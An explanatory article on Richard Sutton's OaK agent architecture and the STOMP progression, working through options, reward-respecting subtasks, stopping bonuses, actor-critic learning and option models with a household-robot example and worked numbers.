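# The OaK architecture and the STOMP progression: how Richard Sutton's agents would set themselves subtasks

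## What is this agent design for, and where did it come from?

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is a proposed architecture for an artificial agent that learns from its own experience for as long as it runs and sets itself problems to solve. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, sketched it with two colleagues in 2022 and has presented it more fully in talks since 2025. OaK belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

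Sutton's goal is a general agent. He told an MIT audience in May 2026 that he wants a design for a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The designer supplies a reward and some rules for learning. The agent has to work out that the world contains doors, cups and people, and which of these are worth practising with. To illustrate how a learner chooses what to practise, Sutton played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described the problems the baby seemed to be setting itself, such as how to get a toy to make its sound again.

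### The loop and the parts of an agent

Take a household robot whose job is to put dirty cups in the dishwasher. Ten times a second it receives an observation (camera pixels, joint angles, the battery reading) and a reward, and it answers with an action, a set of torques for its motors. Suppose the reward is +1 when a cup lands in the dishwasher, −5 when something breaks and zero the rest of the time. This stream of observations, actions and rewards is all the robot ever has to go on. Its main task is to maximise the total reward it receives over time. In the most common formulation later rewards count for a little less, so the robot maximises the expected value of

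R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount rate γ sits just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cup that reaches the dishwasher a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a cup now.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A feature is one number in its internal description of that situation, such as 1 if the kitchen door is open and 0 if it is shut. A domain expert may supply the features, or they may be the activities of units inside a neural network. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. If holding a cup has a weight of 0.4 and an open kitchen door has a weight of 0.2, then holding a cup with the door open has a value of 0.6, and holding it with the door shut has a value of 0.4.

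Those estimates matter because reward is rare. The robot may work for minutes before a cup goes in, and until then it needs another way to tell whether it is making progress. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, provides one. After each step, the agent takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted value of the new state and subtracts the value of the old one. Opening the kitchen door gives 0 + 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4, or about +0.19, and that positive difference strengthens the action that opened the door, long before a cup goes in. Sutton gave Patel a chess example in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Capturing a piece raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise reinforces the capture.

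The robot can also learn a transition model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. Planning means using this model to improve the value function and policy by computation alone. The robot imagines taking an action, looks up the value of the predicted state, and adjusts its value function and policy. If the family moves the dishwasher to the other wall, a robot with a model can update its values without hundreds of new trips, since most of what it knows about the house still holds. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, see the biggest potential gains from planning when an agent lives a long time in a world that changes but mostly keeps working the same way.

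### Why small steps are not enough

An agent that issues ten motor commands a second makes 3,000 decisions during a five-minute errand. If it plans one command at a time, it relates each moment only to the next tenth of a second, so information about a distant reward has to pass back through every state in between. People plan a journey in larger steps, deciding whether to fly or drive and leaving the muscle contractions for later.

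*Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1998), a technical report that became a journal article in 1999, introduced the answer that Sutton has built on ever since, the option. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop and, in this first version, a set of states where it may start. The paper's example of opening a door would suit the cup-clearing robot. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option may start wherever there is a door, and it stops when the robot recognises that the door is open. A single motor command also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so a planner can mix long and short options.

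To plan with an option the agent needs an option model, which skips over everything that happens on the way. From a given starting state *s* it predicts the discounted reward collected during option *o*, written *r(s,o)*, and the state in which the option will stop. The second prediction, *p(s′|s,o)*, combines the probability of stopping in state *s′* with a discount for the time taken to get there. If an option always reaches the hallway in five steps and γ is 0.9, the entry for the hallway is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The planner then revises the value of each state with the rule

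V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible stopping states. Planning with single actions uses the same rule, and only the length of the jump differs.

Sutton, Precup and Singh showed the effect on a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could try to move one cell up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it went in one of the other directions. A goal cell paid +1. The planner repeatedly swept over the whole grid, updating every cell's value. With single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, so after two sweeps most cells still had a value of zero. They then replaced the single moves with eight hallway options, two per room, each leading from anywhere in the room to one of its exits. With these options, two sweeps were enough to find a complete optimal policy, and each sweep took less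 computation because the planner considered only two options in each cell rather than four moves.

That was a favourable case, as they pointed out, because the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved it to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it. The planner needed the single moves as well. With both, it came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep, when single moves alone would have given values only to cells within three steps of the goal. Options let an agent find a good plan faster, but they don't increase what it can achieve, since some policy over single actions always does at least as well.

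The report's title refers to the mathematics behind this. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, every action takes one time step. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions may take varying amounts of time, but the theory treats each one as indivisible. Adding a fixed set of options to an MDP produces a semi-MDP, so the existing guarantees that planning converges still apply. But an option is still a policy made of ordinary actions, and the agent can examine and improve it.

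The researchers in that experiment had written the hallway options by hand and given the planner accurate models of them. Nobody can do this for every useful skill in an ordinary house, let alone in a world the designer has never seen. By 2022, a common approach was to pose subtasks, which are problems the agent works on besides the main task, such as reaching a doorway that many routes pass through. Each subtask yields an option, the option yields a model, and the planner uses the model. Sutton and colleagues named this sequence the STOMP progression, for SubTask, Option, Model and Planning, and traced all four steps back to the 1999 article. OaK is a proposal for an agent that runs the sequence by itself, starting from features it has also made.

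### The Alberta Plan

The proposal first appeared as one stage in a longer research programme. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) laid out five to ten years of work toward long-lived agents that learn to predict and control their sensory signals in a world vastly more complex than they are.

The design starts from a "base agent" with four components: perception, reactive policies, value functions and a transition model. Perception condenses past experience into a state, which for the robot should include the cup it passed on the landing two minutes ago and can no longer see. The reactive policies choose actions quickly, and the value functions evaluate how things are going. The base agent comes from what Sutton (2022) called the common model of the intelligent agent, an outline meant to fit psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience as well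 as AI. The main change is that the base agent may have several policies and several value functions, some of them concerned with quantities other than reward. This leaves room for subtasks, although the base agent doesn't have any yet.

Perception, policies and value functions all have to run on every time step. Planning runs in the background when there is computation to spare, because a robot can't wait for a plan to finish when a toddler is crossing its path. In less urgent cases, the policy may choose an action that gives planning more time, as when a chess player waits to move until sure of the move.

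Two commitments separate the plan from most current practice. The first is that the agent learns only from ordinary experience, meaning its stream of observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of the world. Sutton and colleagues accept that human input can improve performance, but they give it low priority because they think such methods typically don't improve as computers improve. The second commitment, which they call temporal uniformity, is that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. The robot has no training period after which learning ends, and if it learns, plans or constructs new subtasks, it does so on every step. They describe this partly as a discipline they impose on themselves and allow that it may sometimes be better to break it. If they follow it strictly, the robot could set itself new problems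 at any point in its working life, including long after its owners last checked what it was practising.

Several of the plan's twelve steps use general value functions (GVFs), which extend the value function to signals other than reward. With a GVF, the robot could predict, for example, how much charge it will use before it next docks.

| Step | Title in the plan | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
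| 1 | Representation I | Learning from an endless, drifting stream of labelled examples with fixed features, and finding a suitable learning speed for each feature |
| 2 | Representation II | Building new features out of old ones and discarding the least promising |
| 3 | Prediction I | Repeating steps 1 and 2 for GVF predictions about a live stream of signals |
| 4 | Control I | Repeating steps 1 to 3 for choosing actions |
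| 5 | Prediction II | Extending the GVF methods from discounted totals to average reward per step |
| 6 | Control II | Collecting test problems that run on without resets |
| 7 | Planning I | Planning for average reward |
| 8 | Prototype-AI I | A first complete agent, with a model that looks one step ahead and no options |
| 9 | Planning II | Choosing which states to plan about, and in what order |
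| 10 | Prototype-AI II: The STOMP progression | Turning the highest-ranked features into subtasks, options and models for planning |
| 11 | Prototype-AI III: Oak | Continually replacing the least useful features, subtasks, options and models |
| 12 | Prototype-IA | Using such an agent to amplify the intelligence of another agent, human or artificial |

The order puts hard problems early, in the simplest setting where they arise. Sutton has described this as a retreat, according to *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022), an article from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. The Alberta Plan says to expect frequent departures from the order and warns that the last steps are the least concrete. It also says, in describing step 8, that an agent without options would be "weak and limited in many ways", so much depends on steps 10 and 11. Sutton has since described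 step 2 as almost the most important. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast with the co-founders of the company Oak Lab, he explained that an agent able to keep training a deep network could also keep its model of the world up to date.

### Why learn during operation?

A manufacturer could instead train the robot thoroughly beforehand and ship it with its knowledge fixed. Sutton has two main arguments against this. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of AI and finds that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who built in their own knowledge did better for a while, then lost to general methods of search and learning that could use ever more computation. Sutton concluded that designers should build agents that can make their own discoveries. His second argument is the big world hypothesis, published with Khurram Javed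 in 2024, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their case that more computing power won't close this gap, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. So the agent can only ever hold rough approximations, and it does best to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in, including details the manufacturer couldn't have taught it, such as where a particular family leaves its cups.

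The bitter lesson is the weaker support of the two. It generalises from history, and Sutton told Patel that it need not hold for the next seventy years. The big world hypothesis bears directly on learning during operation, but it gives no reason to start from nothing, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that any amount of training beforehand is fine so long as learning doesn't stop afterwards. Some researchers also doubt the hypothesis itself. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* sets it beside the rival "platonic representation" hypothesis, under which models that master more tasks have fewer possible solutions and may converge on the process that generates reality. An agent trained in a simulation that accurate could go to work without further learning. It would still have to find out about the cups, but there is less disagreement about how to handle such details. Sonya Huang, who interviewed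 the two men for Sequoia Capital, suggested that today's assistants already handle personal details through context, the text a model is currently working from, while the weights hold the skills common to all users. Javed replied that context can play a part but that the weights still have to be able to change. Sutton wants such details to go into the weights, where they can shape a policy specific to the agent's surroundings.

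### From options to OaK

- April 1998: Sutton, Precup and Singh issue the options framework as a technical report. The journal version follows in 1999.
- February 2022: Sutton, Machado and colleagues post their paper on reward-respecting subtasks, which names the STOMP progression.
- October 2022: the current draft of the Alberta Plan places STOMP at step 10 and "Oak", as its authors then spelled it, at step 11.
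- August 2025: Sutton presents the whole architecture at the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC). The abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) puts feature construction in front of the four older steps, which makes FC-STOMP. It also specifies that every component learns continually and that each learned weight has its own step size, which the agent learns as well.
- December 2025: Sutton gives an invited talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* is almost word for word the same.
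- 13 May 2026: Sutton delivers the Dertouzos Lecture at MIT. The abstract from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, gives the five steps in plain words: create a feature, pose the subproblem of achieving it, learn to solve the subproblem, learn a model of the solution, and plan with the model.

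## What makes a subtask reward-respecting?

In their 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues argued that a subtask should keep counting the main-task reward while the agent works on it. They call such subtasks reward-respecting. For example, if the feature to be achieved is an open kitchen door, the household robot could learn to open the door as fast as possible, whatever it knocks over on the way, or to open it without losing reward. The planner later has to work with whichever skill the robot has learned.

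### Subtasks as general value functions

To compare subtasks, they wrote them all as general value functions (GVFs), which can add up signals other than reward. A GVF has four parts:

- the policy π, which chooses the actions
- the stopping function β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state
- the cumulant c, which is the quantity to add up
- the stopping value z, a final amount that depends on where the agent stops

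If the agent starts in state s and stops after K steps, the GVF is the expected value of

c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹c(S_K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the states it passes through. The stopping value arrives together with the last cumulant, so it carries the same discount. Stopping ends the sum and has no effect on the world. The robot is still standing where it was, and another action or option takes over.

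A subtask fixes c and z. Solving it means finding the option, which consists of π and β, that maximizes the expected sum.

The main task fits this form. Its cumulant is the reward, and the agent is never allowed to stop. A shortest-path subtask, such as reaching a doorway quickly, has a cumulant of −1 on every step. Its stopping value is zero at the doorway and minus infinity everywhere else, so the agent does best by reaching the doorway in as few steps as possible and can't gain by stopping elsewhere.

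In a curiosity-style subtask, the cumulant measures how new a state is to the agent, often as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The cumulant on the hundredth visit is then a tenth of its value on the first. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) used a neural network to estimate this quantity from images. The agent explored with a policy that maximised the reward plus 0.01 times the estimate, so a cumulant can also combine reward with another signal.

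### Why count the reward, and why change the stopping value?

A reward-respecting subtask is a GVF task whose cumulant is the main-task reward and whose stopping value depends on, but doesn't equal, the estimated main-task value of the state where the option stops.

A subtask counts both the reward along the way and the value at the end because the planner keeps the option with the largest sum of the two. Sutton and colleagues define an option as useful if its model gives the largest total in at least one state, since otherwise the plan would be the same without it. If the robot breaks a glass on its way to the door, that option's total is five points lower. An option that avoids breakages but ends in a low-value state will rarely have the largest total either.

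Each subtask needs its own stopping value, different from the estimated value itself. Suppose a subtask did use the estimated value, the estimates were accurate, and the robot's best course of action from the living room was worth 0.6. If the robot followed that course for five steps and stopped, the reward from those steps plus the estimated value of where it stopped would total about 0.6. The total would be the same if it stopped after fifty steps, so the best policy for the subtask would be the one that already solves the main task. Solving such a subtask "would probably add nothing new", as Sutton and colleagues put it. Two subtasks with this stopping value would also be the same problem.

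Their tests of the option-critic, a 2017 method by Bacon, Harb and Precup, provide some support for this. The option-critic learns options directly from the main-task reward and has no separate stopping values. In a grid of four rooms, it rarely found four distinct, useful options, and some of them looked random over most of the grid. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping values, because the option-critic also learns accurate values only for states its options are likely to visit. Sutton and colleagues think different stopping values would not have fully solved that problem.

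### The bonus for attaining a feature

The stopping value they propose starts from the estimated value, the weighted sum of features written w·x(s), and changes a single weight. For the subtask of attaining feature i, take out that feature's contribution, wᵢxᵢ(s), and put it back with a more optimistic weight Wᵢ:

zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + Wᵢxᵢ(s)

The bonus weight Wᵢ is one of the largest values that wᵢ has taken over time. Subtracting the estimated value from zᵢ leaves the stopping bonus, (Wᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s), which the agent gets for stopping where the feature is high.

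The robot's usual weights are 0.4 for holding a cup and 0.2 for an open kitchen door. Suppose the door's weight has risen to 0.7 after parties, when cups cover the living room. The subtask for the door uses 0.7 as its bonus weight, replacing the usual 0.2. Stopping with the door open and a cup in hand is then worth 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, of which 0.5 is the bonus. Stopping with the door open and no cup is worth only 0.7, so the robot has a reason to bring a cup. If the door is shut, there is no bonus, and stopping with a cup is worth the usual 0.4.

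The robot may therefore stop with the door still shut, which a shortest-path subtask would not allow. If the robot finds something more valuable on the way, the best solution may be to take that instead.

The current weight wᵢ cancels out of the formula, so the door's stopping value stays the same when its own weight falls on a quiet day. The robot can practise then and have the option ready for the next party. When the weight returns to 0.7, the bonus disappears and the stopping value equals the estimated value. By then the main task gives the robot reason to open the door, and the planner can use the option it learned earlier.

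This also explains why some features don't need a subtask. If an open door always contributed 0.2, the robot could learn that number once and planning would never need to change it. Sutton and colleagues therefore recommend subtasks only for features whose weights are sometimes high and sometimes low. A weight may vary because the world changes, as it does after a party, or because the agent is still correcting its estimates. They expect the model to be accurate and stable while the value function is still unsettled. Their example is chess, where the rules are completely known but a player can only approximate the value of almost every position.

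The Alberta Plan, which selects features by rank instead, also suggests subtasks for combinations of features. In one version, the agent collects the usual reward and, when it stops, receives an amount proportional to each chosen feature. The robot could then aim for an open door and a cup in hand at the same time.

A subtask defined by a feature can be reused in more situations than one defined by a complete state. Bagaria and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to grab a cup from a cluttered table. If its subgoal is to recreate a state it has seen before, every other object on the table has to be in the right place too, and the robot needs a new skill for each arrangement. A subgoal that depends only on the cup covers all of them. Subtasks defined by features also work when the agent can't observe the whole state, which is one reason Sutton and colleagues like them.

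### A detour and a shortcut

An invented example shows how large the bonus weight has to be before it overrides the reward. A robot is crossing the living room towards the kitchen door, one floor tile per step. The feature is being at the door, and nothing else there has any weight, so the stopping value equals the bonus weight W. A detour round the edge of the room takes 12 steps and has no penalty. A shortcut takes 6 steps, but steps 2, 3 and 4 are on a rug, where the owners have set a penalty of 1 for each step. The discount rate is 0.99.

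With the discounting in the GVF formula, the two routes are worth

- detour: 0.99¹¹W ≈ 0.895W
- shortcut: 0.99⁵W − (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) ≈ 0.951W − 2.94

The robot collects the bonus six steps earlier by taking the shortcut, which increases the bonus's value by about 5.6% of W, but it loses 2.94 in reward. The shortcut is better only if W is above about 53.

| Bonus weight | Value of the detour | Value of the shortcut | Better route |
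|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.99 | Detour |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.57 | Detour |
| 50 | 44.77 | 44.61 | Detour, just |
| 100 | 89.53 | 92.16 | Shortcut |

Even when the subtask counts the reward, the robot will cross the rug if the bonus is large enough to outweigh the reward lost by crossing. As the bonus weight grows, the solution approaches the shortest path. Sutton and colleagues saw the same trend in a small gridworld.

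A robot that delivers a cup every few minutes should not have a bonus weight near 53, provided its weights reflect the reward it can actually get. A cup in the dishwasher is worth 1, and even a robot that earned 1 on every step forever would have a value of only 100 at this discount rate. A weight that large is still possible, because individual weights can exceed the total value when overlapping features cancel each other out, and a temporary overestimate could be recorded as one of the largest values. The definition also doesn't specify how far back the agent should look. In their experiments, Sutton and colleagues set the bonus weight by hand, usually to 1.

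The threshold also depends on discounting. Under average reward, which the Alberta Plan adopts in its later steps, a delay loses the agent the reward it would normally have received in that time. In the example, both routes end at the same door with the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect which route is better, however large its weight. The shortcut saves six steps but reduces reward by 3, so it is better only if the robot normally receives more than 0.5 reward per step. The bonus would still affect whether the robot goes to the door at all.

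### Subtasks that ignore the reward

Most earlier methods chose subtasks without looking at the reward along the way. One large family looks for bottlenecks, small sets of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of finding them. McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that appear in successful runs and not in failed ones. They scored each state by multiplying the probabilities that it appears in each successful run and that it is absent from each failed run. The kitchen door would score well if the robot passed through it in every run where it delivered a cup and in no others. This method requires somebody to sort the runs into successes and failures, so Stolle and Precup (2002) looked instead for states that the agent keeps visiting while it solves many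 different tasks.

The Q-Cut algorithm of Menache and colleagues (2002) builds a graph of the moves the agent can make between states and finds the weakest set of links whose removal would separate the start from the goal. In a house, those links usually run through a doorway. The agent then gets a separate reward for reaching the doorway and learns an option that goes there.

A reward-respecting subtask can target a bottleneck, and the targets in Sutton and colleagues' gridworld experiments were hallways. Choosing a doorway as the target determines where the option should go. The approaches differ in the cumulant and stopping value, which determine what the agent may give up to get there.

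Other methods replace the reward with a different signal. Sutton and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Jaderberg and colleagues whose subtasks add up a quantity computed from the pixels the agent sees. The eigenoptions that Machado, Bellemare and Bowling introduced in 2017 use the layout of the environment. Their method computes a matrix called the Laplacian from a graph of the states and the moves between them. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives every state a number. In a house with two wings joined by a corridor, the smoothest eigenvector that isn't constant would be low at the far end of one wing and high at the far end of the other.

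An eigenoption's cumulant is the change in that number from one step to the next, and its stopping value is zero. If the number goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.8, the robot collects 0.2 and then 0.5. Apart from discounting, these changes add up to the final number minus the starting one, so an eigenoption is also a way of reaching states where a particular feature is high. But the subtask leaves out the reward along the way and the value of everything else about the stopping state. A robot could smash a row of glasses on its way to the other wing and still succeed completely at the subtask.

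### What if there is no reward to respect?

Marlos Machado helped develop both eigenoptions and reward-respecting subtasks, and his most recent work makes a strong case for ignoring the reward, at least at first. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) points out that reward-based methods have no signal to learn from where rewards are sparse. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns the smoothest functions of the Laplacian from screen images while it plays. For each function, it trains one option to raise it and another to lower it.

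They tested Wayfarer on ten hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to find keys and avoid skulls before scoring anything, its median score was 5,108. Rainbow and IQN, two established agents without options, had medians of zero, and the human reference score is 4,753. In the detective game Private Eye, after 6% of training, a single option could lead the character to a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with ordinary actions. Wayfarer did much worse than Rainbow in Beam Rider, with a median of 5,168 against 17,143. Across the ten games, a version with options had a median human-normalised score 2.5 times that of a version without them, but the mean was only 1.2 times as high.

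These results don't test the argument for reward-respecting subtasks directly, because Wayfarer doesn't learn option models or plan with them. It also takes account of reward at a different point, when selecting what to do. A separate network learns how much game reward to expect from each option and chooses among options and ordinary actions accordingly. If an option usually leads to disaster, the agent can avoid the damage by not using it, but then loses a skill that might have been useful with a safer route.

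The objection about sparse rewards does apply to feature attainment. Before the household robot has delivered its first cup or broken its first glass, it has no evidence that any feature matters. If all its weights start at zero, they stay there without varying, so every bonus weight is also zero. The 2022 definition, followed literally, gives such a robot no subtasks worth solving. The gridworld experiments avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the bonus weights while the agent's value estimates were still zero. An agent that has to find its own bonus weights would need another way to reach its first rewards, such as curiosity or eigenoptions.

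Bagaria and colleagues offer another way to choose features without waiting for reward. When novelty spikes, their agent identifies the few features that caused it and makes recreating them a subgoal. In one version, it resets one feature at a time to its earlier, familiar value and checks how far the novelty falls. This agent outperformed agents without options and an agent that tried to recreate whole images in three tests, including Montezuma's Revenge. Its options, like Wayfarer's, ignore the game reward while they run, but reward helps decide which option the agent selects.

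Ignoring the reward caused a problem for Lintunen and Machado. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the smoothest function that the agent learned from raw images followed the two slowest cars. An option could collect its internal reward for the cars' movement without influencing them. They fixed this by also training the network to infer the agent's actions from pairs of images, which pushed it towards things that the agent could control. The feature-attainment formula also doesn't check whether the agent can control a feature. If the weight on daylight rose and fell, for example, the robot could earn a stopping bonus by continuing its work until sunrise.

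## How does a subtask become an option, a model and a plan?

A subtask gives the agent something to maximise, but the agent still has to learn how to behave, predict where that behaviour leads, and use the prediction in its plans. Sutton and colleagues use the same temporal-difference rule for learning the behaviour and the predictions, with different signals for each. Planning uses a closely related rule, with a predicted outcome in place of a real one.

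### Learning the option

For each subtask the agent keeps two sets of weights. The critic's weights estimate how well the agent will do on the subtask from a given state, and the actor's weights set the probability of each action. This arrangement, known as actor-critic learning, is much older than OaK. After every step the agent computes a single error and uses it to correct both sets:

δ = c + βz + γ(1 − β)v′ − v

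Here v is the critic's estimate for the state the agent has just left, and v′ is its estimate for the new state. The cumulant c is the ordinary reward if the subtask is reward-respecting. β is 1 if the option stops in the new state and 0 if it continues, so the two middle terms reduce to the stopping value z if it stops or the discounted estimate γv′ if it continues.

Suppose the subtask is to open the kitchen door, and stopping with the door open and no cup in hand is worth 0.7. The robot starts at the closed door, where the critic's value estimate is 0.5. It turns the handle, the door opens and the option stops. With a reward of 0, the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. If the robot also knocks a glass off the shelf while opening the door, the reward is −5 and the error is −5 + 0.7 − 0.5 = −4.8.

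The two corrections are

- critic: w ← w + αρδx
- actor: θ ← θ + α′ρδ∇ln π(a|s)

where x holds the features of the state the agent left, and α and α′ are step sizes. The ratio ρ equals 1 when the agent is following the option it is learning about. With a step size of 0.1, an error of +0.2 adds 0.02 to the critic's weight for every feature that was equal to 1.

The gradient ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction in which changing the actor's weights would most increase the probability of the action just taken. The weights move in that direction if the error is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. If the actor stores a separate preference for each of four equally likely actions, the error of +0.2 raises the preference for the chosen action by 0.015 and lowers the other three by 0.005 each.

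The full rule also includes an eligibility trace, a fading memory of recently active features that lets one error correct the estimates for several earlier states. Sutton and colleagues set this memory to zero in their experiments, which gives the short form above.

### When does the option stop?

The critic also settles when to stop. Its estimate vᵢ(s) is what the agent expects if it takes at least one more step towards subtask i, and the stopping value zᵢ(s) is what it gets by stopping now. The option stops whenever

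zᵢ(s) ≥ vᵢ(s)

Suppose the robot has opened the door but has no cup. Stopping now is worth 0.7, and stopping with a cup would be worth 1.1. If the robot can pick up a cup in 10 steps, continuing is worth 0.99⁹ × 1.1, or about 1.00, so it continues. If the nearest cup is 60 steps away, continuing is worth only 0.61, so the option stops. The two choices are equally good at about 46 steps, or four and a half seconds for this robot.

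Sutton and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a gridworld of two rooms, where the subtask was to attain the feature for the hallway between them. The learned option stopped either in the hallway or at the main task's goal in the second room. When the agent was in the second room, the option took it back to the hallway for the stopping bonus if it was close to the hallway, and to the goal if it was close to the goal.

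The rule works poorly early in learning. All the estimates in that experiment began at zero, and because a tie means stopping, the option initially stopped everywhere. Cells next to the hallway were the first to get positive estimates, which made continuing better than stopping in those cells. The area in which the option continued could then spread outward.

### Learning about an option without following it

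An agent with a hundred subtasks can't practise them one at a time. Off-policy learning lets it learn about all of them from whatever it happens to be doing. For each subtask, it multiplies the correction by an importance-sampling ratio,

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

where π is the option's policy and μ is the policy the agent is actually following. In the two-room experiment, the agent wandered at random and chose each of four moves with probability 0.25. If the option would choose "down" with probability 0.75, a move down has a ratio of 3. If the option would choose "up" with probability 0.05, a move up has a ratio of 0.2. Random wandering contains too few of the moves the option favours, and the ratio makes up for this by giving each of them more weight.

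Each subtask has its own ratio for the same step, so a robot carrying a cup to the kitchen can also improve its options for opening the door and docking with its charger. The agent treats the main task as one more subtask, with an option that never stops. In a small world with a separate table entry for every state, the estimates converge to the exact values if the agent explores enough and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

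The ratio can only reweight what the robot has experienced, so a robot that never touches a door handle can't learn to turn one this way. Large ratios also make learning erratic, especially with eligibility traces, because the ratios from successive steps multiply. An option that always makes the same move has a ratio of 4 whenever random wandering matches it. Over twelve matching steps the product is almost 17 million, although the fading of the trace reduces its effect. The experiments avoided this multiplication by using one ratio at a time, and Sutton and colleagues list longer traces as something still to try.

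### Learning the model

An option model has a reward part and a state part, which covers where the option stops. If the agent describes its situation by features, the state part predicts those features, discounted for the time taken:

n(x, o) ≈ expected value of γᴷx(S_K)

where K is the number of steps before option o stops and S_K is the state in which it stops. Suppose the door option always takes 12 steps and ends with the door open, and half the time the robot has also picked up a cup. At γ = 0.99, the entry for the open door is 0.99¹², or about 0.89, and the entry for holding a cup is about 0.44.

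Each of these predictions is a general value function, so the agent can learn it with the same error δ. The agent already has the option's policy, so it uses only the critic's half of the rule.

| What the agent learns | Cumulant c | Stopping value z |
|---|---|---|
| The main task | Reward | None, because the agent never stops |
| An option for attaining feature i | Reward | Estimated value, with the bonus weight for feature i |
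| The reward part of an option's model | Reward | 0 |
| The state part of an option's model, for feature j | 0 | γ times feature j |

The γ in the last row corrects an apparent error in the 2022 paper. Sutton and colleagues define the state part with a discount of γᴷ, but their printed update uses the feature without γ. This makes the discount γᴷ⁻¹, so single actions are not discounted. The corresponding rule in the 1998 report includes the γ.

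A simpler way to learn a model would be to run the option to its end many times from each state and average the results. In 1998 Sutton and colleagues compared this with step-by-step learning in their grid of four rooms. The agent chose at random among single moves and hallway options, and each move had a noisy reward that averaged between −1 and 0. One learner updated an option's model only when that option finished. After every move, the other learner updated the model of each option that would have made the same move. The second learned significantly faster, and this kind of learner can also model options the agent has never run.

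In the 2022 experiments, the agents learned their options first and the models afterwards. The intended architecture learns both at once, so each model will have to be learned while its option is still changing. Size is also a concern, because a linear model needs one weight for every pair of features. The 72-cell two-room grid required 5,184 weights per option, and 10,000 features would require 100 million.

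### What does an average leave out?

The state part of the model is an average, so it may describe a situation that never occurs. Suppose another option ends half the time with a cup in the robot's hand and the door shut, and half the time with no cup and the door open. Ignoring the discount, the model predicts 0.5 for each feature, although each is always either 0 or 1 when the option ends.

*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares models of this kind with two richer alternatives. A distribution model gives the probability of every possible outcome, but it can be enormous. The averages of 100 features take 100 numbers, while describing how every three features vary together takes a million. A sample model produces one possible outcome at a time. It is compact, but the planner has to draw many samples to learn what usually happens.

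Wan and colleagues showed that a planner loses nothing by using the average, so long as the value function is a weighted sum of the features. The proof takes one line, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages:

E[w·x′] = w·E[x′]

With the robot's usual weights, the outcome with the cup is worth 0.4 and the outcome with the open door is worth 0.2, for an average of 0.3. Half a cup and a half-open door are also worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

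This fails if the value depends on a combination of features. Suppose that having a cup and an open door together is worth an extra 1, and the value function calculates this by multiplying the two features. The average state, with each feature at 0.5, then gets a bonus of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a combination that never happens. Wan and colleagues fix this by adding a third feature that equals 1 only when both of the others do. Its average is zero because the combination never happens, and the value function is a weighted sum again. The features can be arbitrarily complicated, and can include the outputs of a neural network. Sutton and colleagues suggest that extending the features may be better than giving up the linear value function, though the agent then has to find the combinations that matter.

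A linear model can be inadequate for planning even when the value function is linear. Wan and colleagues built a world with two states that shared a single feature, equal to 0.5 in one state and −0.1 in the other. Learning values directly from experience gave that feature a weight of 8.89, while planning with the best possible linear model gave 0.953. Planning with the best nonlinear model would also have given 8.89, provided the planner updated each state as often as it appeared in the data. The 2022 gridworlds avoided the problem because every cell had its own feature, so a linear model could store a separate prediction for each cell. It could not do this for a robot whose features overlap.

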